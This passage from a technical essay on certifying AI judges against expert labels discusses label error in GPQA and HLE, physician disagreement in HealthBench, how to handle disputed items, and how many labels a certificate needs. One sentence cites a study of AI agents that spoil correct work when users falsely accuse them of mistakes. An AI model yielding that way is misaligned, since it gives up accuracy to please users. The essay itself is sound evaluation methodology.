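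The organisers had two further objections to audits by outsiders. Some questions draw on the contributors' own experiments, so a literature search may not confirm the answer. Some multiple-choice questions ask for the most plausible of the given options, while outside reviewers looked for evidence that the answer was right in general. Both points could explain some of the conflicts FutureHouse found. But even a correct answer is a poor basis for a calibration set if only its author can verify it.

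The organisers of HLE estimate a disagreement rate of 15.4% for the whole benchmark. They recruited students from top American universities to solve a sample of 200 questions in full, and passed any errors the students flagged between students, question authors and organisers until all agreed. They then removed or revised questions with similar problems and repeated the audit on another 200 to get the final estimate. With a sample of 200, the estimate is uncertain by about 5 points either way, so the rate may not differ from the 18% for biology, chemistry and health. Some of the students may also have had less training than a domain expert as defined here.

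### What HLE-Verified found

*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough check so far. The team works at Alibaba, which also makes some of the models the team later tested. Outside experts judged the question, answer and worked solution of every item. Several models also attempted each question eight times to see whether they could reproduce the answer. In-house experts then confirmed 668 of the 2,500 questions (27%) as correct in their original form.

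Two teams of experts independently proposed corrections for questions that looked repairable, and in-house experts settled on a final version. They repaired 1,143 questions (46%). The other 689 (28%) remain unresolved.

This doesn't mean that 73% of HLE is wrong. Zhai and colleagues repaired questions only in mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science, where they thought experts could check the results reliably. A doubtful history question therefore stayed unresolved, whatever was wrong with it. Some repairs also changed only the worked solution, which isn't used to score models.

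Judging by the models' scores, the experts corrected the wording or answer of roughly a quarter of the text-only questions, though some of the errors were in notation. This estimate assumes that a model does equally well on the unchanged questions before and after the repairs. The change in its overall score then equals the change on the corrected questions multiplied by their share of the total. GPT-5.2 gained 9.95 points overall and 38.04 on the corrected questions, which gives a share of 26%. The same calculation for the other models gives between 24% and 29%.

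Defective answers were usually wrong rather than vague or incomplete. Incorrect answers made up about 70% of the answer defects in chemistry and 97% in biology and medicine.

Models scored about 30 to 40 points higher on the altered questions after the repairs, and Zhai and colleagues take this as a sign that the repairs work. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the models had helped identify suspect questions and suggest repairs. Some of the gain would have appeared even if the experts had wrongly sided with the models.

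One repair shows how hard it can be to say who is right. In speculative decoding, one language model drafts text and another accepts or rejects each piece. The question was how often the second model accepts the draft if both models are the same. The original answer was slightly less than always, because a graphics processor rounds numbers differently in the two steps. The repaired answer is always, as the theory predicts. An engineer might well defend the original answer, and the experts could have avoided the dispute if the question had been explicitly about either theory or practice.

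HLE's organisers instruct a language model to compare answers with the key without solving the problem itself, so any error in the key becomes an error in the grade. Crowdworkers who compare answers with an expert's reference would also reproduce the reference's errors in their grades.

### How the counting rule moves the rate

The figures for GPQA and HLE come from different ways of counting:

| Questions | What counted as a disagreement or fault | Rate |
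|---|---|---|
| GPQA, full collection | One expert's answer differs from the writer's | 35% |
| GPQA, full collection | The same, without admitted slips | 26% |
| HLE, all subjects | An error that auditors flagged, after discussion | 15.4% |
| HLE, biology, chemistry and health | Several reviewers, with a reply from the author | about 18% |
| HLE, biology, chemistry and health | At least one reviewer objects | 25% |
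| HLE, chemistry and biology without images | Published research contradicts the answer | 29% |
| HLE, chemistry and biology without images | Published research contradicts the answer or leaves it open to interpretation | about 50% |
| HLE, text-only questions | The *HLE-Verified* experts changed the question or answer | about 26% |
| HLE, all subjects | The *HLE-Verified* experts did not confirm the original | 73% |

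The disagreement rate also depends on how many experts review each question. If each expert has a 5% chance of wrongly objecting to a sound question, and they work independently, at least one of three experts will object to 14% of sound questions, and at least one of five will object to 23%. At least two of three will object to less than 1%. A laboratory that adds experts and counts any objection will therefore see its disagreement rate rise, even if its questions and experts are no worse.

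GPQA's figure also depends on whether disagreement is counted by answer or by question. Two experts answered each question, and 35% of their answers differed from the question writer's. The share of questions on which at least one expert differed from the writer could be anywhere from 35%, if the two always made errors on the same questions, to 70%, if they never did. If their errors were independent, it would be 58%.

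For a calibration set with one expert label per item, the most useful figure is how often a second expert, working alone, would give a different verdict. The HLE audits don't measure this, because their reviewers discussed the questions or checked answers against the literature.

### When experts grade open-ended answers

Some studies have measured how often experts agree when they grade answers, as the labellers of a calibration set do. In an early one, Sachdeva, Song and colleagues (2024) hired three people with a degree in the subject for each of seven fields. These experts compared pairs of answers, one from a forum user and one from GPT-4, to questions from an online forum for simple explanations.

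Sachdeva and colleagues measured agreement on the preferred answer with Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, is 0 at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement. Alpha is hard to compare across fields because chance agreement is more likely when nearly everyone prefers the same kind of answer. The last column of the table gives the approximate share of comparisons on which two experts agree, calculated from alpha and each field's overall preference for GPT-4.

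| Field | Preferred GPT-4's answer | Alpha | Approximate agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | 67% | 0.01 | 56% |
| Chemistry | 78% | 0.20 | 73% |
| Biology | 75% | 0.36 | 76% |
| Economics | 86% | 0.31 | 83% |
| Technology | 84% | 0.53 | 87% |
| Law | 84% | 0.59 | 89% |
| History | 91% | 0.52 | 92% |

Physicists agreed least and historians most. Physicists who agree on the facts can still differ on which simplified explanation is better, and historians may have agreed mainly because they nearly always preferred GPT-4. Only about 15% of the questions, or roughly 14 in physics, had labels from more than one expert, so the physics figure could easily be due to chance.

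HealthBench, a dataset for evaluating medical AI, offers far more data. A physician reads a health conversation, a model's reply and one criterion, then decides whether the reply meets the criterion. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 60,896 such verdicts from 186 physicians on 29,511 cases. The physicians split on 22.5% of the cases. Since 94% of cases had exactly two physicians, this is close to the rate at which two experts working independently give different verdicts.

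Again, much of the agreement is due to chance. The physicians judged that the reply met the criterion 77% of the time, so two people giving random verdicts at that rate would disagree on only 35% of cases. After correction for chance, the physicians' agreement is about 0.37 on a scale like alpha's, almost the same as the average of 0.36 that Sachdeva and colleagues found.

According to Borgohain and Mariathas, HealthBench reported lower agreement, between 55% and 75%, both among physicians and between a model and physicians. These figures probably use macro F1, which gives the rarer verdict, "not met", as much weight as the common one. On that measure, GPT-4.1 scored 0.709 as a grader, while physicians scored between 0.57 and 0.73 against one another, depending on the theme of the conversation.

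Experts also disagree when they have plenty of time. *GDPval* (2025) is a benchmark of work tasks from a range of occupations. Experts in each occupation ranked pieces of work without knowing whether a person or a model had produced them, and took over an hour on average for each comparison. They agreed with one another 71% of the time, and an automated grader agreed with them 66% of the time. The dietitians and psychologists in the study by Szymanski and colleagues agreed at similar rates.

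Such figures alone do not show that the automated graders are nearly as good as experts. Two experts may disagree mostly on close calls, while a grader with almost the same overall rate may make serious mistakes on easy items and guess the popular verdict on the rest. A model can also match experts well because it is more consistent than they are. Borgohain and Mariathas suggest this explanation for a jury of models that agreed slightly more than clinicians did in another medical evaluation.

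### Four causes of disagreement

A disagreement rate combines disagreements that have different implications for the labels. In the chemistry example, one chemist might overlook the word "peroxides" and approve the page on Markovnikov's rule, a slip the chemist would correct on a second look. In GPQA, admitted slips made up about 9% of the experts' answers (a quarter of the 35%). The true share is hard to know because some people don't notice their mistakes, and others may admit to one only because they defer to the question's writer.

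HealthBench can't separate slips from other causes of disagreement, because no physician graded the same case twice. In a breast biopsy study that Borgohain and Mariathas cite, pathologists looked again at slides they had classed as atypia, a borderline diagnosis, and gave the same verdict only 53% of the time. Some apparent disagreement between two experts may therefore be variation that a single expert would also show from one day to the next.

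Defective questions are another cause. If the chemistry question left out the peroxides, one chemist might assume ordinary conditions and another might infer from the context that peroxides were present. Both would reason correctly and reach opposite verdicts. HealthBench offers good evidence on this, because a separate group process among physicians had sorted some of its conversations by type of uncertainty:

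| Uncertainty in the conversation | Cases | Physicians disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% |
| Only real medical ambiguity | 2,376 | 13.4% |
| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 3,420 | 28.0% |

Missing information more than doubled the odds of disagreement but explained only about 3% of the variation between cases, so writing clearer questions would help, but most disagreements would remain. Borgohain and Mariathas also could not predict disagreements well from the length of the reply, the wording of the criterion or the medical specialty.

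Experts in the same field can also have different knowledge. The chemists might agree that the peroxides reverse the rule, but only one who has worked on radical reactions may know which spatial form of the product dominates. Similarly, in the HLE review, a single reviewer knew the old paper that settled a question. A majority vote would be the wrong remedy here because the one expert with the relevant knowledge could be outvoted. The drop from 25% to 18% in that review roughly indicates how many objections disappear when experts can exchange evidence, though some of those objections may have been slips.

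HealthBench provides little evidence that differences in specialty cause physicians to disagree. None of the 300 comparisons between pairs of specialties showed a significant difference in disagreement, and physicians did not seem to agree more on cases in their own specialty. But Borgohain and Mariathas had to guess each physician's specialty from the cases the physician had graded, so they could easily have missed an effect.

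Experts sometimes know the same evidence and still disagree because their field has not settled the question. For instance, chemists may dispute the mechanism of a newly discovered reaction. Neither verdict is then a label error, because there is no established answer to compare it with. Some of the 20% of HLE answers that depended on interpretation in FutureHouse's audit may reflect such disputes. However, HLE probably contains less controversy than ordinary specialist work because its rules exclude open-ended questions and subjective interpretations.

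In the HealthBench table, physicians disagreed on 13.4% of the ambiguous cases and 13.2% of the clear ones. The rates are probably this close because the physicians did not have to resolve the medical question. Two physicians who favour different treatments can still agree that a reply should mention both, or that it should state that the evidence is uncertain.

### Answering a question and judging an answer

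The HealthBench physicians judged answers that someone else had written, while GPQA's experts had to come up with their own. So GPQA's rates are only a rough guide to label error in a judge's calibration set.

Judging an answer can be easier than producing one. A chemist who has forgotten that peroxides reverse Markovnikov's rule may remember it on reading an answer that says so. Experts who would give different answers to a question can also agree on which of two given answers is better. In a hypothetical GPQA question, the marked answer is correct, 65% of experts choose it, and the other 35% split evenly over the three wrong options. If the experts must instead choose between the correct answer and one of the wrong ones, about 12% already favour that wrong answer, and another 23% had chosen an option that is no longer available. The label error is about 23% if half of this second group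 now pick correctly, and 12% if all of them do. But if all 35% had originally chosen the wrong answer in the pair, the label error could remain at 35%.

Judging can also be harder than answering. Experts may have to weigh correctness against clarity, or choose between a complete answer with one small error and a correct answer with gaps. A fluent argument for the wrong answer may mislead an expert who would have reached the right answer alone. Multiple-choice questions avoid most of these difficulties, so even a perfect score on GPQA would not show that an expert labels pairs of long answers reliably.

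Rates from grading tasks are therefore a better starting point, but they still need converting into label error. Suppose that every item has a correct verdict out of two possible ones, and that each expert errs independently with probability e. Two experts disagree when exactly one of them is wrong, which happens with probability

d = 2e(1 − e)

The 22.5% disagreement in HealthBench would then correspond to a label error of about 13% for each physician, and the 29% in GDPval to about 18% for each professional. If experts share some errors, as two chemists trained on the same outdated textbook might, they will agree on those items and the true label error will be higher than the formula implies. Where the disagreement reflects taste or real controversy, the label error will be lower, because fewer of the differing verdicts are errors.

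Neither dataset covers graduate-level chemistry, so the laboratory should ideally measure the disagreement rate itself before choosing a labelling plan. It could have two chemists label the same 100 pairs without conferring. If they disagreed on 20, the true rate for similar chemists on such pairs would probably lie between about 13% and 29%. The chemists' written reasons for their verdicts on those 20 pairs would also help show which disagreements were slips and which came from the questions.

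## What should a calibration set do with items on which experts disagree?

Suppose three chemists each label all 500 pairs in the laboratory's calibration set. They agree on 400 pairs and split two to one on the other 100. The judge matches the agreed label on 92% of the undisputed pairs and the majority label on 60% of the disputed ones. These figures are invented, and to keep the arithmetic simple, the judge decides every pair.

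The laboratory could drop the disputed items, use the majority verdict, adjudicate, or keep the spread of verdicts and score the judge against all three chemists. The judge's verdicts stay the same throughout, but its score changes:

| Treatment | Matches | Agreement | What a certificate would cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop | 368 of 400 | 92.0% | Only pairs on which three chemists would all agree |
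| Majority | 428 of 500 | 85.6% | The answer that at least two of three chemists would pick |
| Adjudicate | 398 to 458 of 500, if adjudication overturns 30 majority verdicts | 79.6% to 91.6% | The answer that adjudication would settle on |
| Keep the spread | 421.3 of 500, with part credit | 84.3% | The answer that one chemist, chosen at random, would pick |

### Dropping the disputed items

With δ = 0.10 and the upper bound used earlier, the laboratory could certify about 90% agreement after dropping the disputed items, but only about 83% with majority labels on all 500. The higher figure is valid for pairs on which three chemists would agree. But chemists would split on about a fifth of the pairs the judge grades later, and the laboratory can't remove those because no chemist will have labelled them.

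The 400 remaining items also don't show how the judge handles disputed ones. Its agreement with the majority across the whole workload could be as low as 73.6%, if it disagreed with the majority on every disputed item, or as high as 93.6%, if it never did. A score on a filtered set such as GPQA Diamond has the same limitation.

Dropping disputed items is sound if the laboratory can apply the same rule to new items, and disagreement between models might provide such a rule. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), experts agreed with one another 93% of the time on texts that language models labelled the same way, but only 60% on texts that the models labelled differently. In *CulturalRiddles* (2026), a benchmark of riddles from different cultures, human annotators and two AI judges marked answers. When the judges disagreed about an answer's correctness, the humans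 disagreed 27% of the time, 8.4 times the rate when the judges agreed.

The laboratory could therefore send a chemist every pair on which two models disagree, during calibration and afterwards. This is selective evaluation with agreement between models as the confidence score. It would be a rough filter, since experts still agreed on most of the texts on which the models disagreed. It would also miss many mistakes, because the judges in *CulturalRiddles* shared about two-thirds of their errors.

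### Majority verdicts and spreads

Labeling disputed items by majority vote keeps them in the calibration set, but gives a two-to-one split the same label as a unanimous verdict. If 55% of all chemists prefer the first answer in a pair, the majority of a three-chemist panel will prefer it only 57% of the time, so another panel could easily reverse the label. Some of the judge's mismatches on disputed items may therefore be due to who happened to be on the panel.

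Keeping every expert's answer avoids having to choose one as correct. For each item, the judge's score is the share of chemists who gave the same answer, so on a split panel it gets two-thirds for matching the majority and one-third for matching the dissenter. The judge scores 84.3% overall. The highest possible score is 93.3%, which a judge would get by always picking the majority answer. Two of the chemists agree on 86.7% of items on average, which is a fairer benchmark for the judge's 84.3%.

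The binomial bound requires every item to be either a match or a mismatch. To use it here, the laboratory can draw one of the three labels at random for each item and compare the judge's label with it.

If the judge reports probabilities, the laboratory could also compare them with the share of experts who favour each answer. But three verdicts give a poor estimate of that share. Even if 90% of chemists favour one answer, a panel of three will disagree 27% of the time.

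*Whose Gold?* (2026) describes a line of research that treats disagreement between annotators as signal rather than noise. It also measures AI judges separately against different groups of annotators. A chemistry laboratory would want to measure judges this way if, say, industrial and academic chemists regularly preferred different answers, because pooling their judgments would hide that difference.

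### Adjudication and its risks

When a question has a correct answer, adjudication is most likely to find it, because an outvoted chemist can show the others the evidence. The effect on the judge's score is hard to predict. If the chemists overturn 30 of the 100 majority verdicts, the judge could gain or lose up to 30 matches, which is the range in the table.

The chemists may defer to whoever is most senior. If each of the three dissents equally often, the senior chemist is outvoted on about 33 of the disputed items. If the other two always defer, all 33 labels change to the senior chemist's answer, and the consensus labels on disputed items reflect only one person's opinion.

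*Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026), a report on a model that Thomson Reuters built for legal and other professional work, recommends that experts label items independently before any discussion. It also recommends naming a neutral expert in advance to break deadlocks, so that the person who argues longest doesn't decide the label. In *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026), a study of AI agents that spoil correct work when users falsely accuse them of mistakes, two experts quote the evidence for each label. A third expert reads both rationales and the original material, then settles any disagreement. Leaving the names off the rationales would also help.

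Another risk is anchoring, where an adjudicator is drawn towards an answer a model has already suggested. Suppose the chemists see the judge's verdicts while adjudicating, and adopt the judge's verdict on half of the 40 disputed items where it differed from the majority's. If the other majority verdicts stand, the judge's agreement rises from 85.6% to 89.6%, although the judge is no better. Labellers and adjudicators should therefore not see the judge's output. The protocol in *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* hides automated results from annotators. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), which studies how models respond when users disagree with them, the second expert saw neither the first expert's labels nor the judge's.

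Suggestions from a different model are not much safer if the two models share errors. A model can also affect the labels without showing anyone its answer. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes a human review of 183 items, mostly to settle cases where two AI judges disagreed with each other or with the benchmark's label. If a language model agreed with the human annotator's verdict, the verdict stood. Otherwise, an adjudicator decided. If the annotator and the model made the same mistake, the adjudicator would never see the item. The paper warns that this model may share failure modes with the judges under study.

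Adjudication can also erase the record of disagreement. If the laboratory keeps only the final labels, nobody can later calculate the other scores in the table or tell which items were hard. *ShiJianBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI investment advisers, reports that on its realism score, weighted kappa was 0.71 between two human annotators before adjudication and 0.70 between the judge and the adjudicated labels. The first figure shows that people also found realism hard to score.

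On the benchmark's logic score, agreement was 0.75 among the annotators and 0.89 between the judge and the adjudicated labels. The comparison is biased in the judge's favor because the developers had refined its prompt on the same 300 episodes. A laboratory that refined its judge on its calibration set would invalidate the certificate, since the bound holds only if the labels were not used to develop the judge.

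For organic chemistry, where most questions have a correct answer, I expect the best target to be adjudicated labels on all 500 items, with the original 1,500 verdicts kept alongside them. The laboratory can also report the judge's agreement on disputed items separately, in line with Chehbouni and colleagues' call for non-aggregated results. If the chemists can't settle an item, the laboratory can count it as a disagreement whatever the judge picked. This lowers the score but keeps the item in the sample.

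### Preventing avoidable disputes

Chen and colleagues advise matching experts to items by sub-specialty, because a cardiologist may not be able to label radiology items and a tax lawyer may not know securities law. By the same reasoning, the peroxide question should go to an organic chemist who knows radical reactions. The evidence for this matching is limited, and the HealthBench analysis of it was inconclusive. Even if it reduced disputes, that wouldn't prove the labels were better, because specialists can make the same errors.

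Unclear instructions are easier to fix. Chen and colleagues cite a review of human-evaluation guidelines from major language-processing conferences, which found that 77% had at least one of eight common flaws, such as an ambiguous definition or an unclear rating scale. They suggest having a language model draft the guideline, revising it by hand, and using a model again to look for remaining flaws. The experts then label a pilot batch independently, discuss their differences and revise the guideline. Chen and colleagues say this workflow has served them well in practice, and they consider skipping the pilot the most common cause of low agreement.

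They recommend filling the pilot batch with varied and difficult cases. These cases should stay out of the calibration set, because they are harder than the usual workload and the experts have already discussed them.

*ShiJianBench* also repeats its pilot until agreement is stable, then has two people who did not help write the guideline label 10% of the data. This is a useful check because people who wrote a guideline together may agree based on a shared understanding they never wrote down.

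The guideline should then stay fixed. In *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026), experts discussed their disagreements and reached consensus on 4,032 tutor statements while still revising the codebook. They did not update finished labels when the codebook changed, so some early labels may follow rules that were later dropped. That may be acceptable when developing a codebook, but it would add label errors to a calibration set.

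After the main labelling, Chen and colleagues measure agreement and send only the disputed items back to the experts. They use the reconciled verdict, rather than the majority verdict, as the final label. Rechecking only disputed items saves expert time but misses any error that all the experts shared. The laboratory could estimate how many such errors remain by mixing a random sample of undisputed items into the batch without telling the experts which ones they are.

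### The alternative annotator test

Even with good labels, the laboratory might want to know whether the judge could take one chemist's place on the panel. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, designed a test for this. It needs at least three annotators and typically 50 to 100 items, and it works as follows:

1. Leave out one annotator, for example the first chemist.
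2. For each item, find the share of the remaining annotators who gave the same verdict as the judge, and the share who gave the same verdict as the first chemist.
3. Calculate how often the judge's share is at least as high as the chemist's, and how often the chemist's share is at least as high as the judge's. Ties count towards both figures.
4. Subtract a margin ε from the chemist's figure and use a paired t-test to check whether the judge's figure is significantly higher than the result. The margin reflects the lower cost of the judge. Calderon and colleagues use 0.2 for experts and 0.1 for crowdworkers.
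5. Repeat this for each annotator, with a correction for running several tests. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of them.

In the running example, if each chemist dissents equally often, the judge does at least as well as the left-out chemist on 93.6% of items, and the chemist does at least as well as the judge on 96.0%. The 2.4-point gap is far below the 20 points allowed, so the judge passes, although it could not get a 90% certificate with majority labels.

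The test is easy to pass here because most items are ties. With the same 500 items, a judge that contradicted all three chemists on 24% of the undisputed pairs would still pass, although it would match the majority on only 72.8% of all items.

Passing the test also doesn't prove that a judge is correct. Calderon and colleagues show that for categorical labels, a judge that always gives the majority verdict gets the best possible score. If two chemists share a misconception, the judge scores higher by sharing it too.

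None of the six models in their main experiment passed on MT-Bench, where three experts had compared chatbot conversations, though all six models are now old. The test works badly when many people label a few items each. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), 288 annotators rated ten pairs each, which was too little data to test a model against any one of them. The test is much better suited to three chemists who label every item.

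*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes the need for the same people to label every item. The test repeatedly resamples the items, draws several human labels for each and replaces one of them with the judge's. It then checks whether the mixed labels agree with each other almost as well as the human labels alone. By default, the judge may raise disagreement by at most 10% of its level among the human labels.

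In the chemistry example, pairs of chemists disagree on 13.3% of items. Replacing one chemist in each panel of three with the judge raises average disagreement to 14.9%, a relative increase of 12%. A judge that easily passes the original test would therefore fail a 10% limit on that increase. The newer margin seems more suitable for specialist work because it is stricter when experts agree more.

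Omar and colleagues tried 18 models on 20 datasets, and the models passed in 71 of 201 combinations. With the best prompting method for each model, that rose to 95. This test can't detect errors the judge shares with the human panel either, because those errors increase agreement.

### When several verdicts are acceptable

Some disputes arise only because the labelling form makes experts choose a single answer. Suppose both answers in a pair give the right product, but one explains the mechanism better and the other is clearer about the conditions. Three chemists might find either choice reasonable but split two to one because each has to pick. They might also all happen to pick the same answer, which would make the item look undisputed.

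*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025), originally titled *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, distinguishes forced choice, where a rater picks one option, from a response set, where a rater marks every reasonable option. It proves that forced choices do not in general reveal the response sets, even if raters make no mistakes. A laboratory therefore can't recover the response sets from its old forced-choice labels, but it can add a "both acceptable" option and tell the chemists to use it whenever it applies.

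In the running example, suppose all three chemists would have accepted either answer on 40 of the disputed pairs, and the judge matched the majority on 24 of those. Counting both answers as acceptable gives the judge 16 more matches and raises its score from 85.6% to 88.8%. The certificate would then cover how often the judge picks an answer that the chemists accept. Such a certificate would be of little use if they accepted both answers in most pairs, because choosing at random would also score well.

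Guerdan and colleagues tested five judges, all now old, on a public set of online comments that people had rated for toxicity. Raters could choose only one answer, so the researchers had to assume how often someone who answered "not toxic" or "hard to say" would also have accepted "toxic". When they assumed 30%, the usual comparison with majority labels selected a judge that made the same keep-or-remove decision as the raters on 55% of comments, while the best judge did so on 84%. Their headline result that standard validation can select a judge that performs 34% worse comes from this gap.

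The result depends heavily on that assumption. At 20% or below, the usual method selected the best of the five judges, while one of the measures based on response sets selected a much worse one. Asking the experts directly which verdicts they would accept removes the need to guess. It also required fewer labels in the researchers' simulations, where one rating per item that marked every acceptable verdict selected judges about as well as three forced-choice ratings.

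AI judges can also be too strict about valid alternatives. In *CulturalRiddles*, individual judges rejected 25% to 29% of the answers that people had marked as different but valid, compared with about 5% of those marked simply as correct. If a calibration set recognises only one answer to a question that has several, a judge that rejects a valid alternative is scored as correct.

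## How many expert labels does a certificate need?

For a 90% agreement target, the judge must decide at least 22 of the pairs the chemists label, and 22 are enough only if it agrees with the chemists on every one. Certifying a fairly good judge realistically takes several hundred labelled pairs, and each further specialty takes about as many again.

### The smallest set that can pass

Suppose the judge decides n pairs and agrees with the chemists on all of them. If its true disagreement rate were R, this would happen with probability (1 − R)ⁿ. The upper bound R⁺ is the rate at which that probability falls to δ, so

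R⁺ = 1 − δ^(1/n)

The judge passes if R⁺ is no higher than α, the largest disagreement rate the laboratory will tolerate. With δ = 0.1, this takes at least 22 decided pairs for a 90% target, 45 for 95% and 230 for 99%. The minimum is roughly 2.3 divided by α, so halving α doubles it. Tightening δ increases the minimum more slowly. Lowering δ from 0.1 to 0.01 cuts the permitted chance of a false certificate tenfold but only doubles the minimum for a 90% target, from 22 to 44.

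Most judges will disagree with the chemists on some pairs. This table gives the smallest number of decided pairs that still passes, with δ = 0.1:

| Disagreements | 90% target | 95% target | 99% target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22 | 45 | 230 |
| 1 | 38 | 77 | 388 |
| 2 | 52 | 105 | 531 |
| 5 | 91 | 184 | 926 |
| 10 | 152 | 306 | 1,538 |

Each disagreement requires about 12 to 16 more decided pairs at the 90% target, and about ten times as many at 99%. For an observed disagreement rate of 5%, the bound falls as the set grows, from 18.1% for 1 disagreement in 20 pairs to 9.1% for 5 in 100, 7.6% for 10 in 200 and 6.5% for 25 in 500.

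A spreadsheet can calculate the bound for other combinations. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, Badshah and colleagues write the bound as the 1 − δ quantile of a beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and n − k, where k is the number of disagreements. For 5 disagreements in 100 and δ = 0.1, the formula is BETA.INV(0.9, 6, 95).

SCOPE seems to need fewer labels. Badshah and colleagues varied its calibration set from 50 to 1,000 items with α at 0.10. The average error rate stayed below 10% at every size, and coverage had mostly levelled off by 200 to 500 items. But SCOPE controls only the average error rate over possible calibration sets. Its rule accepts a threshold if ten items pass it with no disagreements, even though the exact 90% upper bound on the error rate is then 20.6%. So the result doesn't show that a laboratory with one set of 50 labels can be 90% sure its threshold keeps the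 error rate below 10%.

### The chance that a good judge passes

A judge can be well within the limit and still fail because the calibration set happens to contain too many of its disagreements. Suppose the laboratory tests a single threshold against a 10% limit, with δ = 0.1. It can allow 1 disagreement in 50 decided pairs, 5 in 100 or 14 in 200. The last three columns give the chance of passing for judges with different true disagreement rates:

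| Decided pairs | Disagreements allowed | True rate 2% | True rate 5% | True rate 8% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 74% | 28% | 8% |
| 100 | 5 | 98% | 62% | 18% |
| 200 | 14 | over 99.9% | 92% | 36% |

With 50 decided pairs, a judge whose true rate is half the limit fails 72% of the time, so a failure on such a small set is poor evidence against the judge. The 8% judge also meets the target, but it would need about 1,400 decided pairs to pass nine times in ten. A laboratory that expects its judge to be that close to the limit should usually relax the target or find a better judge rather than pay for that many labels.

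Adding pairs can lower a judge's chance of passing. The 5% judge passes about 70% of the time with 91 decided pairs but only 59% of the time with 103, because both sizes allow five disagreements and the larger set gives the judge more chances to exceed that limit. The laboratory can't fully control how many pairs the judge decides, so it should aim well above the number it needs rather than for an exact step in the table.

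Labeling another hundred pairs and testing again after a narrow failure gives a bad judge a second chance to pass by luck, so the total chance of a false certificate can exceed δ. A laboratory that wants the option to retest has to plan for it, for example by running two tests at δ/2 each. The minimum number of labeled pairs for a 90% target then rises from 22 to 29.

### From decided pairs to labelled pairs

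The chemists have to label pairs before anyone knows which ones the judge will decide, so the laboratory must divide the number of decided pairs it needs by the expected coverage to find how many to label. In Jung and colleagues' experiments, coverage on TL;DR was 55.7% at a 90% target, so getting 200 decided pairs would require labelling about 360. In their test with models absent from the calibration set, coverage at the same target was 31.8%, which would require labelling about 630.

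A stricter target requires more labels because the judge has to decide more pairs and also decides a smaller share of the pairs it is given. In the same test, coverage was 72.1% at an 80% target. The smallest number of decided pairs that can pass doubles between the two targets, from 11 to 22, but the number of labels needed to get them rises from about 16 to 70.

These figures help explain why 500 has become the usual calibration set size. Jin and colleagues kept that size when they re-ran the method with newer judges. Jung and colleagues used fewer items, 392, only for Auto-J, a small benchmark for testing AI judges. At an 80% target, the judges decided 42.6% of Auto-J items, which would be about 167 of the calibration items. The theorem does not require 500, and a laboratory whose judge rarely disagrees with the chemists could use fewer.

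Fixed sequence testing can fail even with a large set if it starts at too strict a threshold. If only 12 of the 500 pairs reach the first threshold, the bound is 17.5% even with no disagreements. Testing stops there and the laboratory gets no certificate, although a threshold of 0.80 might have passed easily.

The laboratory can avoid this by first running the judge on unlabelled pairs, since getting confidence scores requires no expert time. It can then start at a threshold that about a fifth of the pairs meet. With 500 labels, this gives the first test about 100 decided pairs. A judge with a 3% disagreement rate at that threshold would pass 92% of the time, compared with 51% if only 22 pairs had met it. The judge must pass this test before looser thresholds are tested, so its chance of reaching one of them is at most its chance of passing the first test, and usually somewhat lower.

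More elaborate systems need more labels because they divide δ between several tests. In a chain of three judges, each test runs at δ/3, and each judge has to decide at least 33 pairs to pass at a 90% target. The later judges also have only the pairs that the earlier ones passed on. The conservative variant of *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* needs even more labels because it corrects for every pair of thresholds it searches. With 500 calibration items that all have different scores, there are 250,000 threshold pairs, and the minimum rises to 140 decided items with no errors.

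### One certificate for ten fields

If the laboratory expands from organic chemistry to ten fields, it could draw one calibration set from all ten and issue one certificate without needing more labels. But a judge can qualify for a pooled certificate and still perform poorly in one field, as the earlier mixture of chemistry and other questions showed.

Suppose each field supplies a tenth of the decided items, and the judge disagrees with experts on 3% of items in nine fields and on 35% in the tenth. Its overall disagreement rate is 6.2%. With 500 decided items drawn from this mixture, the judge would pass a 90% agreement target more than 95% of the time.

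The laboratory should at least break the results down by field. About 50 of the 500 decided items would come from the weak field, and the 17 or 18 disagreements among them would be hard to miss. Smaller failures are easier to overlook. A field with a true disagreement rate of 15% would appear to meet the target about 22% of the time, by showing five or fewer disagreements in 50 items. Fifty items are also too few to certify most good fields, as the 28% pass rate above shows.

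Certifying ten fields separately takes about ten times as many labels as a single certificate, or about 3,600 labels at 200 decided items per field and 56% coverage. Even then, a judge with a 5% disagreement rate in every field would pass in all ten only 44% of the time. Each certificate also has a chance of being false. To be 90% confident that none of the ten is false, the laboratory could test each at δ = 0.01. The same judge's chance of passing in a given field would then fall from 92% to 58%, and raising it back above 90% would take about 400 decided items per field.

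Few laboratories will pay for enough expert labels to certify a judge in every field. Certifying it only in the two or three fields where errors matter most, and using expert review in the others, would mislead readers less than a pooled certificate that they take to cover each field.

### Carrying calibration from one field to another

A laboratory with 500 labels in organic chemistry might hope to reuse them in biochemistry. The available evidence on this concerns calibrated probabilities rather than certificates. A judge's probabilities are calibrated if, among the answers it rates 80% likely to be correct, about 80% are correct. Developers often use labelled examples to fit a simple curve that corrects overconfident probabilities. The corrected probabilities are estimates and, unlike a certificate, come with no stated limit on the chance that they are badly wrong.

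Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, fitted such corrections in one domain and applied them in another. They used eight domains, including school mathematics, reading comprehension and programming, with 40 questions each. Two small models, with 1 and 1.5 billion parameters, wrote the answers. Thirteen judges estimated the probability that each answer was correct. Twelve were open models with 1.1 to 9 billion parameters, and the other was Claude Sonnet 4.5. The study tested 1,176 transfers, each a combination of a judge, an answering model and an ordered pair of domains.

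This table covers the 448 main transfers and shows how often the correction made the probabilities worse than leaving them alone:

| Type of correction | Fitted in another domain | Fitted on 16 labels from the new domain |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling (one parameter) | 13% | 9% |
| Platt scaling (two parameters) | 34% | 12% |

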